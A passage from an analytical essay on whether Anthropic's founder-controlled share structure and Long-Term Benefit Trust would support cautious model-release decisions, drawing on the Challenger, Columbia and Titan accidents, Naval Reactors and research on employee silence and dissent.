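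Critics also say the trust lacks expertise in AI safety. Mowshowitz calls it a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the outside lawyers who helped design the trust described it as a group of experts in AI and ethics. Its first members included Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, who left in 2024. Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the areas of expertise trustees should have, followed by national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four current trustees cover the last three fields well, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety.

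The trustees' gap in technical expertise matters less than it would if they had to approve models, because choosing directors mostly means judging people. Bernanke and Stubbs also built their careers outside the founders' circle, so they are less likely to share the founders' mistakes. The gap would matter if the founders gave a confident but incomplete account of a test result. Trustees who could not spot the omission would also struggle to tell whether the directors they had chosen had spotted it.

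### How the trust could lose

The trust can choose a majority of the board, but its appointees have held one only briefly. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, notes that they first became a majority on April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan joined the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the seat was still empty on October 7. That left three directors whom the trust had chosen and three others: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties, so for more than four months the trust's directors could not have outvoted the other three. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

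People outside the company have also suspected for years that shareholders could overrule the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made this criticism based on what Anthropic had published at the time. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) described a law paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but noted that a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. The charter that loops examined contained no such power, so loops presumed it was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

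The share sale changed who could assemble such a majority. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. If that is right, the trust is secure against the founders only while enough employees would side with it, which makes the employees' Class E shares important even though they carry votes on only a few matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the planned employee shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

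### When the founders split four to three

Suppose a test suggests that a new model will help users build weapons, and four founders want to delay the release while three do not. The four control the Class F share, but shareholders do not vote on releases. Executives, above all Dario Amodei, make that decision.

Founder control protects caution best when Amodei is one of the four who want to delay the model. The company then delays it, though the three who disagree can take their case to the board. Public shareholders may be furious about the lost revenue, but they cannot outvote the founders or elect a director the founders oppose.

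If Amodei is one of the three, the four have a harder time. They could use the founders' votes to replace the three directors whom the trust does not choose, including Amodei, but three of seven directors are not a majority, so they would also need the support of at least one of the trust's four directors to order a delay or change the chief executive. Arranging a shareholder vote could also take months, and the model might be on sale by then. The four would do better to go straight to the trust's directors, who can order a delay on their own if all four directors agree and the board decides by simple majority.

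A split among the founders also gives the board useful information. A director who cannot interpret the test can still see that four people who know the company's models well are worried about it. This only helps if the directors hear about the disagreement, and after six years together the four may prefer to settle it privately. Taking a colleague's decision to the board could feel like a betrayal, especially to Daniela Amodei, whose brother made the decision.

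The protection for caution is also more fragile than it looks from the 50.1% figure. If one of the four cautious founders left the company, the remaining six would be split three to three. If they stayed tied on a shareholder vote, the Class F share would be voted the same way as the shares of the public investors it was meant to hold off.

### When all seven founders are wrong

Suppose all seven founders wrongly believe the model is safe. None of them would raise the alarm, and public shareholders who saw the danger could not remove them. The four directors whom the trust elects have the clearest power to correct the founders. If those directors did nothing, the trustees could replace them.

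People with so much shared experience could easily all make the same mistake. In the earlier illustrative example, seven founders whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 provide about as much information as one and a half independent judges. Two equally accurate directors whose errors were unrelated to anyone else's would provide more than the whole founding team. Real directors know much less about the models, and they learn most of what they know from people who work for the founders. They would need another source of information, such as the board's safety committee or outside evaluators, to have a reason to doubt a unanimous team.

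If the trust's directors blocked the release, the founders could accept the decision or try to overrule it. On Mowshowitz's interpretation, they would need the employees' support to overrule it, so a mistake that all seven founders shared would lead to a release only if many employees shared it too. Employees who had worked on the model might recognize the mistake, but they might also trust the founders more than directors they had never met.

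The founders could instead all be too cautious and hold back a harmless model. Investors could not force them to release it, and the trust's directors might see little reason to intervene. That mistake would usually lose the company money rather than cause deaths, and the founders could correct it later.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove their chief executive but could not make his removal last. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Altman had no special voting rights to protect him. Greg Brockman, whom they removed as chair of the board, resigned from the company the same day.

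More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

The staff had several reasons to want Altman back. Many were loyal to him, and many expected to make money from a planned sale of employee shares that the crisis had put in doubt. The directors had also told the staff little more than that Altman had been less than candid, so employees had nothing to weigh against the likely collapse of the company. Some might have supported directors who could point to a particular danger.

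A law firm that reviewed Altman's removal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted him, not out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. The episode therefore shows more about removing a popular leader than about stopping a dangerous release. Altman's return suggests that a leader can have something close to founder control without extra votes if the staff and the main investor would rather lose the board than the leader, though it does not establish that the directors were wrong about him.

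Anthropic's directors would probably find it even harder to dismiss Dario Amodei, because his co-founders have stayed. They include the president, the chief science officer and the chief compute officer, who together run much of the company. If they all left with Amodei, many employees would probably follow, and directors who expected this would hesitate to act. The founders' cohesion may help them argue openly with each other, but it also makes the threat to remove any one of them less credible.

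A divided founding team would be easier to overrule. Ilya Sutskever was the only OpenAI founder who voted to remove Altman, and he changed his mind within days. If three or four of Anthropic's founders publicly supported a board's decision, employees who trusted them would have a reason to stay. The trust's directors could also delay a model's release without dismissing anybody, which should provoke far less resistance. OpenAI's board took no such smaller step in 2023, when the dispute was about Altman himself.

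### Google and Demis Hassabis

Google DeepMind's founders have no such protection, because Google owns the lab. Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026, after 16 years. Whoever first proposed the change, Google could have made it without asking shareholders or the lab's other founders. DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for more legal independence from Google, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

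An owner with this much power can replace a leader whose ideas are out of date without the standoff that OpenAI's board faced, but can just as easily replace one who insists on delaying a profitable model. Outsiders can't tell from the change of chief executive alone whether the lab now judges risk better or worse. But the change shows that a long-serving founder can hand over a frontier lab without most of the staff threatening to resign.

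Founders also have the final say over DeepMind. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who started Google in 1998, hold about half of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. They can correct DeepMind's leaders, whose mistakes probably differ from their own, but ordinary shareholders can do little if Page and Brin are wrong.

### Returns on dual-class shares

The most systematic evidence about founder control comes from dual-class companies, which have more than one class of voting stock. They have become common, making up 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Over their first three years as public companies, the dual-class companies' shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while single-class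 companies' shares trailed by 2.4 points.

This fits the idea that secure founders make better long-term investments. It also fits the simpler explanation that founders of the most promising companies can demand extra votes and still find buyers for their shares, while investors in a weaker company would refuse those terms. In that case the extra votes would be a sign of a good company without making it better.

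Three years is also too short to detect the decline that research on long-serving executives would predict. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel have argued that founders keep their control even as their special insight fades. They recommend that extra voting rights expire on a fixed date unless the other shareholders vote to extend them. Anthropic's founder share can lapse only when founders leave, so a team that never changed would keep its control longest, even if its judgment had been worsening for years.

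Like the studies of executive tenure, Ritter's figures measure financial results rather than safety. They are a reasonable answer to investors who fear that Anthropic's founders will waste their money, but they provide almost no evidence of how those founders will handle a dangerous model.

### Costly restraint

Anthropic's decisions are better evidence, though there are few of them. In April 2026 it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking ability, to selected organizations that would use it to secure their software. It could have sold the model widely. In June it put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, so the restriction on that class lasted about two months.

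It is hard to say how much withholding the model cost the company. The research group Epoch AI found a clear improvement in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but it was unclear whether the model was better at finding them in practice. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is also good advertising. Still, a company interested only in the next quarter's revenue would probably have released it sooner.

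Anthropic took a clearer risk with the Pentagon. Early in 2026 it refused terms that would have let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with other military contractors. When it refused the terms, Anthropic could not have counted on a court ruling in its favor. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court in California ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation.

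The founders made both decisions without extra votes. Their special share did not exist until the public offering in November, so it cannot explain why Anthropic held firm in the spring. OpenAI, where a foundation rather than the founders has formal control, also announced a slowdown in August. The share may matter more from now on, because Anthropic's earlier investors bought into a private company with a well-known mission, while many of its new shareholders may care mainly about the stock price.

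Both decisions were also about who could use a model and for what. Neither required Anthropic to train its next model more slowly, which would cost it more and help its competitors more directly. Anthropic wants the whole industry to slow down together, though Mowshowitz reports that it will bring in outside evaluators on its own. Anthropic has told investors that its business will lose to rivals unless AI helps to build its own successors. Founders who believe this may think a long pause would make the company lose, however secure their own jobs are. But Mowshowitz thinks the company played down its willingness to pay for safety in its prospectus, so its founders may be more patient than that document suggests.

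The founders have less to lose from caution than their shareholdings suggest. When the stock closed at $88.91 on November 20, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $21 billion. If a delay cut the price by 10%, each would lose about $2.1 billion on paper. A founder who keeps the pledge to give away 80% would bear only about $430 million of that, and charities would bear the rest. The prospect of losing $430 million is still a strong reason to hope that a model is safe.

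Leaders with voting control still have to pay the company's bills, and its suppliers can have contractual rights over matters such as late rent, regardless of how many votes their shares carry. Zinner reports that Anthropic has contractual commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. The company expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sale, enough to cover some 20 months of payments at that rate even if it had no revenue. Anthropic could therefore afford to delay a model for a few months now, but a delay would be harder to afford later if revenue grew more slowly than its payments for computing power.

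## What accidents and safe operations show about stable leadership

Accident investigations reveal more than financial results do about how leaders respond to warnings of catastrophe, because investigators can obtain recordings, memos and test data that organizations normally keep private. The best-documented cases involve spacecraft and submarines, not software, but the people in charge had to decide, as an AI lab's leaders do before a release, whether a troubling result was a good enough reason to stop.

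### How a warning sign becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) argues that launching the space shuttle *Challenger* was a mistake and not misconduct. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Vaughan had expected to find misconduct, because the official inquiry's report suggested to her that managers had knowingly gambled to keep to a schedule. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she changed her mind when she read the original records and found that NASA had consistently followed a clear procedure for deciding whether to launch.

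She called the process behind the mistake "normalization of deviance", in which a group gradually accepts departures from its own standards because nothing has gone wrong yet.

At NASA, the departure from the design was damage to the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping between sections of the shuttle's booster rockets. The designers had expected no such damage. When gas first eroded a ring, engineers studied the damage and concluded that the joint could tolerate it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) treats that decision as the turning point. Engineers no longer saw later erosion as a violation of the design, because they had already analyzed and accepted similar damage. When the damage got worse and the shuttle still returned safely, they came to consider the worse damage normal too.

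The evidence was also mixed. Several clean flights usually followed one with damage, and the engineers' repairs seemed to be working. The clearest warning came in January 1985, when a shuttle launched after three unusually cold nights on the pad. Hot gas got past the first ring in one joint and reached the backup ring. Engineers realized they needed data on how cold affected the rings, but the work had low priority because the backup was undamaged and such cold seemed unlikely to return.

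A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Before *Challenger*'s last launch, shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Suppose a manager had initially thought the risk of disaster on each flight was equally likely to be 1 in 50 or 1 in 1,000. If the risk was 1 in 50, there was still a 62% chance of 24 safe flights in a row, compared with 98% if it was 1 in 1,000. After those flights, the manager should have been only 61% confident that the risk was 1 in 1,000.

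An AI lab that has released several models with the same unexplained fault could make this mistake too. A long-standing team may find it harder to correct, because its members approved each earlier release and would have to admit they were wrong every time. But they may also be the only people who remember that the lab once considered the fault unacceptable.

### The night before the *Challenger* launch

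The forecast for the launch was colder than for any earlier flight. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, feared that the rings would not seal properly. At 8:45 the evening before, 34 people joined a conference call from Thiokol's offices in Utah and NASA's Marshall and Kennedy space centers. The engineers recommended a delay and advised against launching below 53°F.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, repeatedly challenged Thiokol's engineers, citing the company's own reasons for approving earlier flights. He asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

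The engineers could not answer with figures because nobody had done the necessary tests. Normally they had to show that a flight was safe, but on this call they had to show that it was unsafe. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later said that he had no data to quantify the danger and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". Others had relevant information but kept quiet because they were not O-ring specialists or assumed that somebody else had better data.

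Thiokol's managers then asked to leave the call to talk privately with their engineers. The two sides did not agree, so the managers voted without the engineers. When they rejoined the call, they withdrew the recommendation to delay. A Marshall official asked whether anyone had anything to add, and nobody spoke. Engineers who still opposed the launch testified later that management's authority had intimidated them and that they were used to handing over their analysis and letting managers decide. The call ended at 11:15, and the temperature at liftoff the next morning was 36°F.

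Mulloy had a reasonable point, because the engineers had approved earlier flights on reasoning that they now wanted to abandon. But a new limit is to be expected when conditions go beyond past experience. The decision depended heavily on which side had the burden of proof. If NASA had required proof that the rings would seal in the cold, nobody could have supplied it and the launch would have been postponed.

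Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them, which put the burden of proof on anyone arguing for weaker ones. A rule like this protects a lab only if its leaders keep applying it under pressure. NASA also expected its engineers to prove that a flight was safe, but it dropped that expectation the night before the Challenger launch, when they could not.

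### Counting signs of groupthink

Esser and Lindoerfer (1989), in *Groupthink and the space shuttle challenger accident*, tested whether the launch decision fitted Janis's groupthink model. They marked each statement in the official inquiry's report that was evidence for or against one of the model's conditions, symptoms or defects. They found 88 such statements, about two-thirds of them evidence for groupthink. In the 24 hours before the launch, the ratio of evidence for groupthink to evidence against it rose and then stayed high.

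Their coding offers little support for the idea that a close-knit team caused the disaster. They found little evidence that members were attached to one another, had similar backgrounds or had a biased leader, according to *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* by Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues. They found some evidence of high stress, and more evidence of symptoms such as explaining away warnings, pressure on dissenters and an illusion of unanimity.

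Other researchers coded the same inquiry report differently. Esser reports that Moorhead and colleagues concluded in 1991 that the group was cohesive and that its leaders had pushed a preferred answer. Esser reached the same two conclusions in a separate analysis in 1995 but, unlike the 1989 coding, found no sign of an illusion of invulnerability. Careful readers of the same document disagreed about whether the group was cohesive, which suggests that the label depends a good deal on the reader.

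The rise in the final day is also hard to interpret. The investigators knew how the flight had ended and probably looked hardest for mistakes in the last hours. The 34 people on the call worked for different organizations in three places, so they were very different from seven founders who have shared an office for years. The call is clearer evidence that rank can silence people, which could happen at a lab whether its leaders are old friends or barely know each other.

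### *Columbia* and the limits of replacing people

By the time NASA lost a second shuttle, in 2003, it had new administrators and had reorganized its safety offices. This time the fault that managers had come to accept was insulating foam breaking off the external fuel tank during launch and striking the shuttle. The design did not allow for this, but after years of safe returns managers treated the damage as a maintenance problem. When a large piece of foam hit a booster in October 2002, they classified the incident as less serious than earlier ones and postponed the deadline for fixing the problem until after *Columbia*'s next flight.

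On that flight, foam hit *Columbia*'s left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers asked for Defense Department images of the damage, but program managers canceled the first request because it had not gone through proper channels. The managers then asked the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the images but did not explain how. The engineers needed the images to show that the damage was dangerous. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, kept describing foam as a maintenance issue. She was also due to manage the next launch, which she did not want to delay. *Columbia* broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

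Changing NASA's leaders had not removed the old way of judging risk, which survived in official classifications, tight schedules and a review process that started from earlier approvals. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that the agency could not solve its problems just by having people retire, resign or change jobs.

Turnover had even done some harm. After NASA handed much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor in 1996, experienced engineers moved to other jobs and less experienced ones took over management roles. Booster engineers had left a written record of their growing concern before *Challenger*, but the board found no similar record about foam.

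OpenAI's rapid turnover therefore may not prevent normalization. A new executive who inherits a list of known faults marked "acceptable" may never learn how weak the reasons for accepting them were. A founder who remembers those reasons could reconsider the decision, though Katz's engineers suggest that people who have worked together for years often don't.

The similarity between the two accidents is less independent evidence for Vaughan's theory than it appears. Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares them, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. The similarities in what engineers and managers did are well documented, but another author might have put more of the blame on budget cuts or individual managers.

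### One founder in control of the *Titan*

Stockton Rush ran OceanGate, a company that took paying passengers to see the wreck of the *Titanic*. On June 18, 2023, its submersible *Titan* imploded on the way down, killing Rush and four others. Rush had co-founded the company in 2009 and took over as chief executive when the other founder left in 2013, according to *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

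The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) calls the deaths preventable. It lists inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection as the main causes, and also blames a toxic workplace culture and weak regulation. *OceanGate Titan*, an article by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, reproduces the Coast Guard's findings about Rush, who was chief executive, board secretary, chief pilot, main investor and, in practice, safety officer. The investigators concluded that he had deliberately sidelined the directors. Board meetings were mostly presentations of his plans, and a retired admiral who had joined to help with regulation had no background in marine safety.

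David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected *Titan*'s first carbon-fiber hull in January 2018. He reported visible gaps in the material and places where its layers were coming apart. At a meeting on January 19, Rush said that Lochridge's idea of the right way to work was "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". OceanGate dismissed Lochridge four days later.

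The company scrapped that hull the following year, so Lochridge's worries about it were well founded. The hull that imploded was its replacement, built in 2020, and the NTSB found similar flaws in it. According to the Coast Guard, the new hull had made only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 meters, before it took passengers toward a wreck at about 3,800 meters. OceanGate made *Titan*'s record look longer by counting 49 dives in the scrapped hull, which made up most of the total. This was another case of treating past survival as proof of safety.

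In July 2022 people aboard *Titan* heard a loud bang as it neared the surface. The NTSB concluded that layers of the hull had probably separated and that OceanGate should have taken *Titan* out of service immediately. The company's sensors had recorded signs of the damage, but its staff analyzed the data badly and did not realize what had happened. When a contractor passed on passengers' concerns about the bang, a director told her she had a bad attitude and lacked an "explorer mindset". The company sent her home before her contract ended.

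Rush knew the industry's rules and publicly boasted of breaking some of them. Investigators said he would probably have faced criminal charges had he survived (Michigan Public, 2025). Vaughan described a different failure at NASA, where the accepted standard shifted gradually and most managers believed they were following the rules. Honest and conscientious leaders protect a lab better against deliberate rule-breaking than against a gradual shift in standards.

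OceanGate employees on the last expedition told the NTSB that safety was a priority, and one said the company encouraged people to speak up. But they named trips in small boats as the biggest hazard, while former employees complained mainly about the submersible's design. People who distrusted the design had been more likely to resign or lose their jobs, so those who remained in 2023 were a biased sample. A survey asking a lab's current employees how safe it is would have the same problem.

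The NTSB put more weight on engineering than on Rush's personality. It identified an inadequate engineering process as the probable cause, and weak regulation and the misread sensor data as contributing factors. Its probable cause statement does not mention workplace culture. A more open company with the same engineers might still have misread the data, though someone would have been more likely to catch the error.

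OceanGate is a poor model of a long-standing founding team. By 2023 Rush had been chief executive for ten years, but one co-founder had left long before, staff turnover was high, and the company was on its third director of engineering. A researcher who averaged the time its managers had worked together would probably have classed the team as fairly new. No Anthropic founder has the kind of control Rush had, but the six other founders can check the chief executive only if some of them would oppose him.

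### Naval Reactors and long service

Admiral Hyman Rickover led Naval Reactors, the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, for about three decades, until 1982. The program is responsible for the reactors in the Navy's ships and submarines from design to disposal. Its directors now serve terms of at least eight years. When the Columbia Accident Investigation Board studied the program in 2003, the Navy had more than 5,500 reactor-years of experience without a reactor accident. If the risk was constant, that record implies with 95% confidence that the rate was below about one accident in 1,800 reactor-years.

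The record covers only reactors. The Navy lost two nuclear-powered submarines in the 1960s, the *Thresher* and the *Scorpion*, while Rickover was in charge of propulsion. After the *Thresher* sank, the Navy set up a separate program, SUBSAFE, to prevent flooding.

The board found that Naval Reactors' leaders asked for minority opinions and bad news. If nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers had to examine it critically themselves. At NASA, by contrast, the board found that people struggled to get dissenting views to the top, and that launch reviews required signatures from everyone responsible, which produced agreement but left no one accountable.

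This rule about silence is useful for a team whose members think alike, because their quick agreement would prompt more checking. It would help less if the managers doing the checking had the same background as the rest of the team.

Naval Reactors also separated decisions about safety requirements from responsibility for costs and schedules. A NASA program manager had to weigh safety, cost and schedule together and could waive some requirements, whereas Navy program managers could not waive a safety requirement on their own authority. Under the Navy's arrangement, a director who stays for eight years gains knowledge without also gaining reasons to relax the rules. Most AI labs do not separate safety decisions from commercial responsibility so clearly. Their chief executives have a large say in safety decisions and are also responsible for revenue.

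Some of the program's other practices work against the isolation that Katz found in long-standing engineering groups. Senior headquarters staff regularly rotated into field jobs. The program recorded the reasons for every technical requirement, so newcomers could see why the Navy had adopted it and whether those reasons still applied. The program also studied other organizations' failures, and from 1996 to 2003 it taught more than 5,000 of its people about the *Challenger* accident. NASA's senior managers attended one of the sessions.

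The pace of technical change may matter as much as the Navy's habits. Reactor design changes more slowly than AI, so what a director learned ten years ago is more likely to still be true. A lab could copy those habits and its leaders' knowledge could still go out of date within a couple of years.

Rickover was famously domineering, so he isn't a simple example of open leadership. He personally interviewed the officers who wanted to join his program, which could easily have filled it with people like him. The board described the program 21 years after he left, so its findings don't show how he handled dissent. They show that long terms at the top can coexist with an excellent safety record, but not that the long terms caused it.

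### The Large Hadron Collider and the difference between process and conclusion

Before the European laboratory CERN started up the Large Hadron Collider, a few critics feared that the particle accelerator would create microscopic black holes that might grow and swallow the Earth. Physicists expected any such black holes to vanish at once. Some critics sued, but courts rejected their suits on jurisdictional grounds and never ruled on the danger.

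Johnson (2009), a law professor, asked in *The Black Hole Case* how a judge could have decided. Courts usually call expert witnesses, but everyone qualified to testify had a personal stake, either in a career in physics or in their own survival. CERN reported that half the world's particle physicists came to it for their research, so a court would have struggled to find experts with no ties to it. Johnson proposed that judges look into how likely the scientists were to have relied on bad theory, made errors, neglected a danger or been biased.

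This criticism was about how physicists judged the risk, and it could have been completely right even if the collider was safe. The main argument for safety was that cosmic rays, some with more energy than the collider's beams, have been hitting the Earth and other bodies for billions of years without destroying them. A version of the argument based on dense stars deals with the objection that black holes made by cosmic rays might pass straight through the Earth. A physicist outside CERN could check this reasoning without trusting anyone who worked there.

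The collider has since run for years without harming anyone, but that does not prove that the safety review was sound, because a panel that would have approved anything would also have been right. If a review always approves safe experiments and approves dangerous ones 90% of the time, its approval raises the odds that an experiment is safe by a factor of only 1.1. Confidence in the collider had to come from the argument about cosmic rays.

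The same reasoning applies to a lab's founders. Showing that they are too close to each other, or too invested in a release, gives outsiders a reason to discount their assurance that the model is safe, but it does not show that the model is dangerous. Outsiders should then look at the evidence itself, but labs rarely have evidence as good as billions of years of cosmic rays. Much of the evidence about a new model comes from tests that the lab designed and ran. The less outsiders can check for themselves, the more they have to rely on the insiders' process. In 2009, Johnson expected courts to face similar cases about other technologies, including artificially intelligent machines.

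### Linking leadership to accident rates

The studies of executive tenure described earlier did not count accidents, though such statistics could in principle settle questions that single cases cannot. Accident rates are also hard to compare between organizations, as figures on rocket launches show. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research center, independently verifies that US Air Force rockets are ready to launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with this check and 14.6% for commercial launches.

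The board credited the independent check with greatly reducing engineering errors. But nobody assigned rockets to the two groups at random, so the fivefold difference could also reflect more reliable Air Force designs or higher spending on each launch. The figures are about outside checking, and neither they nor the Navy's record with reactors isolates the effect of team tenure.

A study that isolated the effect of stable leadership on accidents would need a lot of data, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose companies with newer teams have a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, and companies with long-standing teams have a 2% chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 2,300 years of company experience in each group. Five AI labs would take more than 900 years to supply the combined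 total of about 4,600.

Researchers can study more common events, such as product recalls, minor injuries and near misses, but counts of these events are ambiguous. A company may recall more products because its goods are worse or because its leaders act sooner. A team that welcomes bad news will record more near misses than one that punishes people for reporting them. If long-standing teams had fewer reported incidents, they might be safer, or their employees might have stopped reporting problems.

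### Cases chosen for how they ended

Most of the cases here are well known because people died, and this distorts what they seem to show. Suppose managers overrule their engineers' objections 100 times, and two of those decisions end in disaster. Investigators will study the two disasters and find an ignored warning each time. They will probably never look at the other 98, so they cannot tell how often engineers object to decisions that turn out fine. Naval Reactors has the opposite problem, because the board picked it as an example of success. There may be less successful programs whose leaders also stayed for years and asked for minority opinions.

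Comparing decisions within one organization avoids some of this bias. NASA kept flying shuttles despite damaged O-rings and falling foam, but it also stopped launches, sometimes for months, to deal with faulty wiring and cracked parts in the shuttle's fuel lines. Its managers heeded warnings and accepted delays when a fault had an obvious link to losing a shuttle, but not when years of safe flights had led them to class the fault as routine.

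The equivalent evidence at an AI lab would be its list of known faults, showing when and why leaders accepted each one. An outsider could compare those faults with the ones that delayed a release to see whether the accepted faults were less dangerous or just more familiar.

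## How employees' objections reach the leaders

A lab's list of faults includes only those that somebody reports, and the person who notices a fault rarely decides what to do about it. Testers, monitoring staff and the researchers who train a model usually notice faults first. At a company of Anthropic's size, most of them probably have at least one manager between them and the founders. An objection can fail because an employee never voices it, a manager doesn't pass it on, or a founder hears it and carries on regardless.

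### Fear, futility and the manager in between

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Thirty-four recalled keeping quiet with a boss about something they thought important. The most common reasons were fear of looking like a complainer and fear of damaging a relationship, but a quarter thought that speaking would make no difference. These obstacles need different remedies, because a ban on retaliation may reassure a tester who is afraid to speak but does nothing for one who has seen leaders ignore earlier warnings.

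People also follow general rules about speaking up that they may never have tested on their current boss. James Detert and Amy Edmondson described several in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), including never going over a manager's head, never embarrassing a boss in public, and never raising a problem without solid data or a solution. The rule about data does the most harm when a danger is new, because the first person to suspect it seldom has solid data. The Morton Thiokol engineers, for example, could not quantify the risk of launching *Challenger* in the cold.

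Managers have their own reasons to soften bad news. In a 1962 study of managers and their subordinates, William Read found that those who most wanted promotion were the least accurate in telling their bosses about problems. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), Ethan Burris found that managers thought less of employees who challenged existing practices than of those who suggested improvements to them, and were less likely to support the challengers' ideas. A tester who wants to stop a release is making that kind of challenge.

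Even a small chance that each person fails to pass on a warning can add up to a large chance that it never reaches the chief executive. Suppose an employee who sees a serious flaw has an 80% chance of reporting it, and each of two managers has a 70% chance of passing the report on. The warning then has a 39% chance of reaching the chief executive. If all three chances are halved, it has a 5% chance.

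This changes how much a leader can learn from hearing no objections. If five employees notice the flaw and their warnings travel separately, the chance that none gets through is 8% in the first lab and 78% in the second. The same silence is therefore fairly good evidence of safety in the first lab and almost worthless in the second. If all five employees report to the same two managers, the chance that no warning gets through is much higher than 8% even in the first lab, because one manager can block every warning.

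### Whether the leader seems open

Edmondson calls a team psychologically safe if its members share a belief that they can take personal risks there, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Members of safer teams discussed errors and asked for feedback more often. Teams that did so performed better, as rated by outsiders who used their work.

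Amy Edmondson's study of eight hospital units found that units with better leadership had higher recorded rates of medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to report them. A count of objections at a lab would be similarly ambiguous, since a high number could reflect either more problems or a greater willingness to raise them.

*Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* (Detert and Burris, 2007) used surveys of 3,149 employees and 223 managers in a restaurant chain to study how leaders encourage employees to speak up. Employees spoke up more when they thought their manager was open to ideas and acted on them. Openness was more consistently related to speaking up than an inspiring leadership style, even after Detert and Burris controlled for employees' personality, job satisfaction and other differences. Openness seemed to work by making people feel safe, and it mattered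 most for the best performers.

These studies were surveys, so some managers may have seemed open because their staff already spoke up for other reasons. Suggesting a better way to run a kitchen is also much easier than telling a chief executive to cancel a product worth billions of dollars. The finding about strong performers probably applies best to AI labs, since a lab's most capable researchers are often the ones who can recognize an unfamiliar danger.

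Psychological safety is specific to a team, so seven founders can feel safe disagreeing with one another even if a new tester doesn't feel safe disagreeing with anyone. Founders who have argued bluntly for years may overestimate how easy it is for others to do the same. Detert and Linda Treviño found in *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (2010) that leaders several levels above employees affected whether those employees thought speaking up was safe and worthwhile, even with little direct contact. Dario Amodei's habit of answering staff on an internal channel could therefore help, because it lets an employee bypass the managers in between. But an employee who asks a question where thousands of colleagues can read it also breaks the rule about not embarrassing the boss.

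### Sincere dissenters, assigned critics and AI

A leader who hears too few objections can order someone to object as a devil's advocate. This appeals to a close team because nobody has to fall out with a friend. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone played the role. In some of the role-playing groups, members did not know what the devil's advocate really thought. In others they knew, and the advocate argued either for or against their own view.

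Sincere dissenters led their groups to produce more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates did, even those who argued for what they believed. The role itself therefore seems to have weakened the effect. In a related experiment, people facing a devil's advocate mostly thought of more arguments for the view they already held.

Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported in 2002 that devil's advocates reduced groups' tendency to look only for information that supported their views, though genuine disagreement reduced it more. A founder asked to argue against a release might find a flaw in the plan, but colleagues who know the founder supports the release have little reason to change their minds.

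Researchers have recently tried having an AI model voice dissent. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), Lee, Hwang and colleagues put 96 people into 24 groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" who disagreed with them. The groups used an online chat to discuss decisions such as whom to promote. In one condition, the AI posted a counterargument every eight turns, usually phrased as a question. In another, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own, so the seniors could not tell whether a point came from a person or the AI.

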